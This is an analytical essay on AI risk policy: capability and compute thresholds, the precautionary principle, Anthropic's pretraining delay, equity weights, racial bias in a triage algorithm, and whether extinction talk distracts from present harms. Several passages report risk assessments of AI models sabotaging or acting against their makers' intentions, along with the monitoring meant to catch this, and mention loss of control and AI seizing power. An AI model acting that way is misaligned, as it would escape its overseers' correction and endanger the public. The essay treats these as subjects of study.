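Most existing AI rules don't mention a tolerable number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from thresholds based on something easier to measure. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as help a novice obtain a biological weapon. A compute threshold is based on how much computation was used to train the model.

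Compute is the easiest threshold to measure but the least directly tied to actual harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

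Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one must have stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues support this for now, but they want companies to choose the capabilities by working backwards from a risk threshold. For an engineered pandemic, the work might go as follows:

1. The company adopts a limit on harm. If it chose WHO's, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would cost an average of five years per person, so its yearly chance would have to stay below 1 in 5 million.
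2. It estimates how someone could get from the model to the harm. Suppose that 100 people a year would try to cause such a pandemic, and that none would succeed without AI.
3. It works out how much help is tolerable. The model may raise each attacker's chance of success by no more than 1 in 500 million.
4. It looks for the ability that would give that much help, and makes it the capability threshold.

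The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the method is hard to apply. A company can test whether a model helps students with laboratory work, but no test could determine whether the model raises a terrorist's chances by 1 in 500 million or 1 in 5,000. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and gave little thought to how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood may set its threshold too strictly, since attackers might not have access to the model or society might have strengthened its defences.

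When companies judge the overall risk, they tend to use words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. A reader who considers a risk of 1 in 10,000 very low and one who would reserve the phrase for 1 in 50 million could both agree with such a report.

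There is a reasonable case for stating the threshold in words rather than as a number. The estimates behind any number would be unreliable, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate if its product launch depends on one. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors judge each step of an attack so that no one person controls the result. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

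Governments can also change thresholds to suit their goals. For decades, American regulators have assumed that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt fixed limits, as part of a plan to build many more reactors, partly to power data centres. According to the essay on forever chemicals, no new evidence prompted the order. The essay recommends distinguishing between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, as a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report did. An AI company that tests its own model and then decides to release it is doing both and can easily confuse them.

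Company thresholds also leave out most of the near-term harms. The thresholds that Koessler and colleagues reviewed dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy, categories that don't cover biased triage or air pollution from data centres. Koessler and colleagues see no reason to ignore discrimination just because it is hard to measure, though they suggest that companies start with harms such as deaths.

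### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds before observing the progress that the threshold describes. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave safety researchers too little time to keep up. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect its models improving as much in one year as they otherwise would in two, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

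In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on what it had observed from current models. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said the model had probably not met the threshold on its own.

The rule is a clear example of precaution. Test scores reveal an acceleration in research only after it has happened, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the company's private figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the line by 15 July. Zinner reports that the private figures implied an acceleration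 of 1.97 times, just short of double, and that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the line.

Anthropic's planned response once the threshold is met is less impressive. The company plans to record its critical development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and from its own models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Its policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It therefore accepts expectation as a reason to act but promises only part of the action it thinks is needed. Outsiders also can't judge the expectation, because the company withheld forecasts that might help its competitors.

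METR's review of a different part of the August report shows how much depends on the burden of proof. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also unsure that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

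This review would not be enough to restrict Anthropic's models if a regulator had to prove they were dangerous, but it would count heavily against Anthropic if the company had to prove they were safe from misalignment. The review will also become less reassuring as models improve, because METR's reason for thinking the risk is low applies only to models that can't yet do enough damage.

The review was fairly brief and used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

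### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong forms of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every policy creates some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from side effects but lets others die while they wait. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice the dangers that come easily to mind and forget the rest.

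Amodei's September essay puts AI in the same position. He writes that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave authoritarian states to build it, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Someone who took the Wingspread duty literally would have to prevent all of these outcomes.

Sunstein's objection has little force against the Rio wording, which only permits precaution. In the same book, he also defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. Under it, a government that can't assign probabilities may take special care to avoid the worst outcome, as long as it considers the cost. Loss of control is the sort of risk he had in mind, although the principle doesn't specify how much care is enough.

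The philosopher Daniel Steel answered the wider objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that the paralysis comes from leaving the rule vague. A usable version has to name the kind of harm that triggers it, the evidence required and the measure to take. Steel then asks whether the measure is proportionate, which for him means passing two tests:

- Consistency: the measure must not itself threaten a harm that would trigger the same rule on the same standard of evidence.
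- Efficiency: among the measures that pass, a government should prefer the one with the lowest costs and side effects.

A precautionary rule avoids paralysis if it is applied consistently, to the precautions as well as to the original risk. Suppose biased triage software harms some patients but saves more. A rule that requires action on plausible evidence of deaths can't justify withdrawing the software, because that would cause deaths too, but it can justify asking the supplier to correct the bias.

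For loss of control, the rule might apply only when there is a plausible path to human extinction. Delaying AI medicines could cause many deaths, but it would not end humanity, so the rule can recommend a delay without also forbidding it. This removes the contradiction, but a 30-year pause during which millions of people died of diseases that AI could have cured would also be consistent. Efficiency would favour a shorter pause only if it gave enough protection, and Steel's tests don't set a limit on how many deaths are acceptable.

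Amodei would say that an indefinite pause fails the consistency test, because authoritarian states might use the time to build dangerous AI first. Lifland (2026) disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he recommends pausing research as soon as possible to gain time for a deal with China, and resuming slowly if China is determined to race. The two apply much the same rule, but they differ over what China would do and whether one or two extra years would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe.

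### Testing a six-week delay

Anthropic has taken a real precaution to which these tests can be applied. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft.

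The delay passes the consistency test easily. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up only part of that lead, while a pause of several years would use up all of it, so his objection has more force against the longer pause.

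Efficiency is harder to judge, because the delay does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project modelled a median postponement of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Judging by the modeling, this could gain more time than his other concession, though it looks smaller, if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress.

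| Measure | Modelled effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |

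In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results are not an independent check on Lifland's. They point out that Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". By that standard, even 126 days is too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop.

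But the length of the delay is a poor measure of the pretraining decision, since its main purpose was to let safety work catch up. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. The reassignment is a real sacrifice for the company, and it may reduce the risk more than the postponement does.

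The DALY arithmetic roughly indicates how much the safety work would have to achieve. If AI would eventually prevent 25 million DALYs a year, postponing that benefit by two and a half days would lose about 170,000 DALYs. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the safety work would make up for the loss by reducing that chance by about 0.4 per cent for a single year. That seems a modest requirement for 100 people, though nobody could observe whether they had met it. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10 million, removing the risk entirely for a year would avert only 41,000 expected DALYs, so no amount of safety work could make up for the loss.

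So the delay is probably worthwhile for anyone who takes extinction seriously, but much too short for anyone who thinks making AI safe will take years. Proportionality rules out precautions that are too weak as well as those that are too burdensome, though critics of precaution usually mention only the burdensome ones.

### Risks above the limit

Applying the WHO limit to all five example risks shows what a threshold can't do. The estimates for the two catastrophic risks average the expected DALYs from the earlier calculation over the world's population. The estimates for the near-term harms are based on American figures and a population of about 335 million, for which the limit would allow 335 DALYs a year.

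| Risk | Compared with the WHO limit |
|---|---|
| Loss of control, at an assumed 1 in 10,000 a year | 5,000 times the limit |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 500 times the limit |
| Air pollution from data centres, all uses | 15 to 27 times the limit |
| Air pollution from data centres, AI's share | About 3 times the limit |
| Self-harm linked to chatbots | Over the limit at five deaths a year at age 14 |
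| Biased triage | No estimate |

Every risk with an estimate exceeds the threshold, and self-harm very likely would too if anyone had counted the deaths. A government that adopted the threshold would have to act on all of these risks. A minister couldn't justify ignoring pollution on the grounds that extinction is worse, or ignoring extinction on the grounds that nobody has proved it could happen. But the government would still need another way to decide which risk to address first.

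The government could rank the risks by how far they exceed the limit, but that would again mean ranking them by expected DALYs, this time per person exposed. The top of the list would still depend on the disputed probability of loss of control.

Trying to get as many risks as possible below the limit would be worse. Cutting AI's share of data-centre pollution from three times the limit to the limit would avert about 700 DALYs a year. Cutting the risk of loss of control from 5,000 times the limit to 4,999 times would avert 8,200 expected DALYs a year, but the risk would still be far above the limit.

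## How does weighting for equity change the ranking?

Expected DALYs and the WHO limit count a lost year of life the same whoever loses it. Public health researchers usually also ask who loses it. One reason is practical, since an average can hide a hazard that severely harms a few groups, and a remedy aimed at everyone may miss them. Another is moral, since poor people tend to have fewer healthy years, and many people think it is worse to take a year from them than from someone who can expect a long and healthy life.

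An equity weight is a multiplier that makes a loss count more when it falls on people who are already worse off. With a weight of 3, one DALY lost in the poorest fifth of the population counts as much as three lost elsewhere. Biased medical triage is the natural test because the harm is that some patients get less help than others who are no sicker.

### How a risk score underrated Black patients

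In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It did not sort people in an emergency department. It picked out those with complex illnesses for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments, which is triage in the broad sense because places are scarce. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. They could see what went into the algorithm, what score came out and how ill each patient turned out to be, so they could trace the bias to its source:

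1. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, which no database records directly.
2. The developer used the next year's medical costs as a stand-in. Sicker people generally cost more, and insurers already keep track of costs.
3. The algorithm predicted those costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race, and did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.
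4. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that mistrust and doctors' own prejudices also play a part.
5. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underrated Black patients' illness. At the score that brought automatic entry to the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8.

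The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No hospital could quite achieve this, because the simulation used illnesses recorded after the algorithm had made its prediction. Comparing new algorithms that the researchers trained gives a better guide to what a hospital could gain. Black patients made up 26.7 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted chronic conditions, and 14.1 per cent when it predicted costs.

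Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Chance could explain the difference.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company then worked with the researchers to make the algorithm predict a mixture of cost and health instead of cost alone, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

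This is unusually good evidence of bias, but it can't supply the missing DALY figure for triage. Obermeyer and colleagues counted illnesses and places in the programme, not the health that patients lost by missing a place. Estimating that loss would require measuring how much the programme helps the people who get in.

### What researchers have found since

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that Obermeyer's finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The algorithm's maker ran its own check on patients nationwide, which answers the objection about a single centre, but that check still involved only one algorithm.

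Hospitals may now be able to catch this kind of mistake early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that compares possible stand-ins for need before anyone builds a full model. In a test on insurance claims, it needed data from only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, to pick the stand-in that produced the least bias.

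Choosing a better stand-in won't fix every biased system. A review of AI in American health care, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, describes asthma prediction models with an error rate 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off ones. This was partly because 41 per cent of the poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24 per cent of the others. Bias is common but not inevitable, since the review also found a model of patients' social risks that worked about equally well for every racial group.

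Chatbots raise the same problem. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on emergency triage and found that they handled missing data better than older machine learning models, which may encourage hospitals to adopt them. But *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that in earlier studies, general-purpose models changed their advice when told a patient's race or sex. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public directly, so no nurse or doctor checks its advice for mistakes.

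How much harm all this does is still unclear. *AI Triage in Primary Care* reports signs that people on low incomes and ethnic minorities do worse under telephone and digital triage, but says there is little quantitative data.

### Who uses AI

Who receives the harms and benefits of personal AI use depends on who uses it. Parikh and colleagues report a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults in which 73 per cent without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent with at least a bachelor's degree. Use of AI for health followed a different pattern, with Black adults reporting the most, at 30 per cent, compared with 16 per cent of White and 9 per cent of Hispanic adults. Parikh and colleagues think this probably reflects poorer health and the cost of ordinary care more than a liking for the technology.

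The figures for racial groups come from small samples. If one respondent in eight was Black, the 30 per cent represents about 44 people, and the gap between Black and White adults could be from about 6 to 22 percentage points. The gap is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to support a precise estimate.

The survey also can't show which groups AI leaves worse off. If asking a chatbot about symptoms improves health, people without a diploma are missing out, but if it damages health, the harm falls disproportionately on Black adults. Parikh and colleagues count both exclusion and concentrated harm as equity problems. An analyst can't weight either until someone has measured the effect on health.

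### Where the weights come from

Health economists have a method for bringing such concerns into spending decisions. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how each option would change the health of different social groups, as well as the total, and then asks how much total health people would give up for a fairer distribution. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, demonstrate it on bowel cancer screening in England, where people in deprived areas were much less likely to return the test:

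1. They estimated how many healthy years people in each group could expect without screening.
2. They modelled two ways to raise uptake: a basic reminder to everyone, or a more elaborate one sent only to people in deprived areas and areas with many residents of South Asian origin.
3. They subtracted the health that the National Health Service could have produced by spending the money on something else.
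4. They decided which differences in health to treat as unfair. Differences between rich and poor areas might count, for example, and differences between men and women might not.
5. They compared the options on total health and on inequality.

Among a million people, the universal reminder produced about 1,000 more years of healthy life, but the targeted one left less inequality. Which was better depended on ε (epsilon), a measure of how strongly people dislike inequality in health. The targeted reminder was better when ε was above 8, and a survey of the English public had estimated ε at about 11.

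The result also depended on who lost out when the money went to screening. If the cuts fell entirely on the least healthy group, a decision maker with a fairly strong dislike of inequality would choose neither reminder. The same could happen with AI if, for example, a hospital paid for an audit of its triage software by closing a clinic in a poor district.

Economists can turn ε into an equity weight:

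weight for the worst-off = (healthy years of the best-off ÷ healthy years of the worst-off)^ε

*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) assumed that the richest fifth of Americans live 72 healthy years and the poorest fifth 58. The median respondent's inequality aversion (ε) was 9.1, which means that an extra healthy year for the poorest fifth counts about 7 times as much as one for the richest. *An eye on equity*, a study of an eye treatment, uses a similar weight for England.

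The American figure is not very solid, partly because only 440 of the 965 people surveyed gave answers that fitted the researchers' scheme. Of those, 132 chose the programme that favoured the rich in all seven questions, and 154 chose its rival every time, even when the rival gave both rich and poor less. Some of these people may have clicked the same button each time to finish quickly. The median falls between these two groups, where there were few respondents, so a politician who used a weight of 7 could not claim that most Americans agreed with it.

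The weights also depend on how researchers measure healthy life. With inequality aversion (ε) set at 10, *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* found that the weight for the most deprived group ranged from about 5 to 22 across measures. Many countries have no survey of how averse their public is to inequality. *Distributional impact of the Malawian Essential Health Package* assumed an ε of 10 because no one had surveyed Malawians.

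### Two harms of equal size

A weight of 3 is cautious by these standards. Suppose two AI harms each cause the loss of 10,000 DALYs a year, one spread evenly across the whole population and the other falling entirely on the poorest fifth. DALYs lost by the poorest fifth get a weight of 3, and all others get a weight of 1.

| | Evenly spread harm | Concentrated harm |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs lost by the poorest fifth | 2,000 | 10,000 |
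| DALYs lost by everyone else | 8,000 | 0 |
| Unweighted total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Weighted total | 14,000 | 30,000 |

With the equity weight, the concentrated harm ranks well ahead, and it would still rank first if it caused only 4,700 DALYs. The drawback is that a funder who applies the weight would choose to save 4,700 years of healthy life among the poor over 10,000 across the whole population.

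Such a weight could change the order of AI's near-term harms. If three fifths of the burden from American data-centre pollution in 2023 fell on the poorest fifth of people, and suicides linked to chatbots were spread evenly across income groups, about 151 suicides at age 14 would equal the weighted pollution burden. Without the weight, the figure is 96. The analyst would need to know who dies from the pollution, and they aren't always the people who live nearby, as with the Southaven turbines.

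Larger weights have surprisingly little extra effect, because the poorest fifth also bears a fifth of any evenly spread harm.

| Weight for the poorest fifth | How much larger an evenly spread harm must be to outrank one that falls only on them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 times |
| 7 | 3.2 times |
| 22 | 4.2 times |
| 1,000 | 5 times |

If the group given extra weight is a fifth of the population, weighting can shrink the gap between an evenly spread harm and one concentrated in that group by at most a factor of five. If the evenly spread harm is a thousand times as large, a weight of 3 reduces the gap to about 470 times, and an unlimited weight reduces it to 200 times. To reverse the order, an analyst would have to count only the harm to a group smaller than a thousandth of the population.

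Extinction is an evenly spread harm in this sense. At an assumed chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, loss of control accounts for about 410 times as many expected DALYs as the 100,000 assumed for AI's near-term harms. If those near-term harms fell only on the poorest fifth, giving that group's DALYs a weight of 3 would still leave loss of control about 190 times as large. The weight would change the ranking only for someone whose estimate of the chance of loss of control is already close to the break-even probability, which would move from about 1 in 4 million a year to about 1 in 2 million.

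### Ranking incidents by who is hurt

The severity ranking by Vei and colleagues, which needs no DALY figures, depends on who the victims are. They used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording a type of harm and a group that suffered it. They ranked nine groups by how serious they considered harm to each one, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. For each type of harm, they plotted the share of incidents affecting each group against the group's place in the order, and used the area under the curve as the score. With nine groups, the area works out as:

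score = (average place of the affected groups − 0.5) ÷ 9

Ranking harms by score gives a different order from ranking them by raw count. Violations of human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but their score of 0.67 ties them with damage to reputation, behind five other types. Political and economic harms rank first with 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms with 0.73 each.

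The score's formula mostly measures how high the victims rank in the chosen order, although Vei and colleagues describe the score as a measure of concentration. A harm that fell only on artists would be as concentrated as possible but score 0.06. Vulnerable groups, which include children, disabled people and minorities, rank seventh, below government and the general public. A harm that fell only on vulnerable groups would score 0.72, compared with 0.94 for one that fell only on the general public, but most public health researchers would want the harm to vulnerable groups to score higher.

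Vei and colleagues say that their ordering of the groups is only an illustration and that users can supply their own. Swapping neighbouring groups a few times hardly changed the results. Reordering the groups completely could put the score for political and economic harms anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, so the ranking depends on a moral judgement about whose injuries matter most. Equity weights depend on a similar judgement, but analysts can at least ask the public how to set them.

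### Fairness between countries

People who put extinction first sometimes argue that equity gives no reason to rank it lower, because extinction would kill rich and poor alike. They are right on the arithmetic, and equity may even strengthen their case, since people in poorer countries are younger on average and would each lose more years of life.

A catastrophe short of extinction would probably harm people less evenly because, as Faerron Guzmán warns, some countries have far fewer tools for dealing with a health crisis. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic killed 10 per cent of humanity but 15 per cent of the poorest fifth. Giving deaths in that fifth a weight of 3 would make the pandemic's burden 14 per cent larger than if the deaths had fallen evenly. Equity weights can therefore raise the priority of catastrophes as well as present harms.

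Poorer countries also object to how the risks and benefits of AI are distributed. A few rich countries build advanced AI, and Faerron Guzmán expects profit-seeking companies to bring its health benefits to people in rich countries first. If AI cured enough disease to avert 25 million DALYs a year but created an extinction risk with an equal expected loss, the world as a whole would neither gain nor lose in expectation. But if the poorest fifth of people received only a tenth of the health benefit, they would be spared 2.5 million DALYs a year and bear at least 5 million of the expected loss, without having agreed to the trade-off.

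An alignment researcher could reply that a safer system protects a farmer in Malawi as much as an engineer in California, whoever made the decision. That gives poorer countries a good reason to want safety research, but it doesn't answer their complaint. Giving their losses more weight wouldn't either, because that changes how an analyst counts the losses without giving these countries any say over the risk. Faerron Guzmán's proposed treaty comes closer, because its rules would bind companies and governments everywhere.

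### Fairness between generations

Some people extend the argument to people not yet born, who can't vote on AI or sue its makers but may have to live with the results. If a person's place of birth shouldn't affect how much her health counts, her date of birth arguably shouldn't either. On this view, protecting future generations is a matter of equity, and leaving them out of a burden estimate is like leaving out a poor country.

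The main objection is that equity compares how different people fare. If AI killed everyone, future people would never exist, so none of them would have received less than a fair share. By contrast, a Black patient whom a biased algorithm ranks too low exists and has received less than someone else. The missing future may still be an enormous loss, as a longtermist can reply, but the size of that loss is not a reason to give it extra weight for equity.

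The fairness argument is stronger for disasters that people survive. If an AI system took power permanently, later generations would still exist and would live under an arrangement that people alive today had allowed.

Even then, the weight depends on how well future people live. If health keeps improving and they can expect 80 healthy years, a year of their lives counts about a nineteenth as much as a year in today's poorest fifth under the formula with the American ε of 9.1. If a catastrophe leaves survivors' descendants expecting only 40 healthy years, each of their years counts about 30 times as much as one in today's poorest fifth.

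## Does the frame change what people worry about?

DALYs, thresholds and equity weights help analysts set priorities, but most voters and politicians never see these calculations. They worry about the risks they hear described. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement feared that dramatic talk about the future would make people care less about harms already happening. Survey experiments suggest that such talk doesn't have this effect on ordinary readers, at least in the short run. Nobody has run the same test on editors, legislators or funders.

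### The distraction argument

The complaint that superintelligence gets too much attention predates ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study published in 2022, quotes a humanities scholar who admired the stories in books about superintelligence but doubted "that's actually where the greatest risk lies". Critics were blunter a year later, when sources in a Washington Post article cited by *Big bang, low bar* accused people who fear extinction of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

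The argument that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms is most persuasive when applied to the few people who control front pages, committee timetables and summit guest lists. Space on these is limited, so present harms can be left out even if nobody has forgotten them. An executive who warns about a system nobody has built looks responsible without restricting anything the company sells, whereas a rule on companion chatbots would apply to a current product. If legislators then ask that executive how to prevent the future disaster, people harmed by current systems may not get a hearing. A critic can accept this argument and still think extinction is possible.

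Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from editorials, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects, which together draw attention away from present harms:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves.
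- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future systems.

The researchers ask whether each claimed effect of talk about extinction exists, whether that talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. Executives have dominated AI policy, but they also dominated policy on tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

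Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the critics' claims are largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer might remove biased material from its training data without doing anything to reduce the risk of extinction. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

They are convincing about what caused the investment boom, but less so when they cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics, because attention to present harms can grow and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. The veto is also out of date as evidence, since California has now passed laws on both catastrophic risks from frontier AI and companion chatbots. Passing both is evidence against a strict trade-off, but nobody knows what else the legislature would have passed if it had spent that time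 differently.

The distraction argument is easier to test as a chain of four claims:

1. Talk of extinction makes people more worried about an AI catastrophe.
2. That worry replaces worry about present harms instead of adding to it.
3. Editors, legislators and funders then give present harms less space, time or money.
4. People suffer harm that the lost attention would have prevented.

Researchers can show people different articles and measure how their worries change. But legislators could neglect present harms for other reasons, such as lobbying, even if the public's worries never changed.

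### What extinction headlines did to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The researchers balanced each sample for gender and political ideology. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

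Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the many hypotheses tested, and a low p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no result.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
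|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 on a 5-point scale (p = 0.01); +0.31 on a 10-point scale (p = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 on a 5-point scale (p = 0.22); +0.14 on a 10-point scale (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (p = 0.37) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale (p = 0.71) |
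| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (p = 0.051) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale (p = 0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm, rather than distracting them from it. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

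The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just missed the usual cut-off for significance. Study 3 found no such fall, and its margin of error allows for a drop of at most about 0.2 points. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while Study 3 had no British participants, and each person in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind instead of the full list. Either difference might explain the gap, so it would be worth repeating the experiment in Britain.

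By February 2024, the control group could already have read dozens of articles about AI and extinction, many of them in 2023, so the experiment measured only the effect of five more headlines. It can't show the effect of a year of such coverage. Participants also gave their ratings soon after reading, when any effect on worry about catastrophe was probably strongest.

A bigger limitation is that participants can rate both extinction and bias ten out of ten, without having to choose between them as an editor does when deciding what goes at the top of the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, which are closer to real choices, but they based their main test of distraction on the ratings.

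In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The study is good evidence that extinction headlines don't make ordinary Americans stop worrying about present harms, but it did not sample legislators, editors or funders.

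### Health messages about AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that describes AI to one group as a public health problem and to another as a security or extinction problem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested campaign messages. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18 covering six themes, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition.

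Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 placed existential risk fourth.

The poor result for mental health suggests that the word "health" won't necessarily persuade people. One message, a first-person line about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real, pulled the average down. The other two did neither well nor badly. Messages about children did well however the researchers worded them, and people in focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Chatbot-linked self-harm fits both themes, so a campaigner might get further by presenting it as a danger to children than as a mental health problem.

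The test shows which messages people prefer, but not what they do afterwards. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they want public pressure over everyday harms to lead to rules that would also help against catastrophes. They therefore have a reason to look for a message that works, but no obvious reason to want the extinction message to rank last.

### Health messages about climate change

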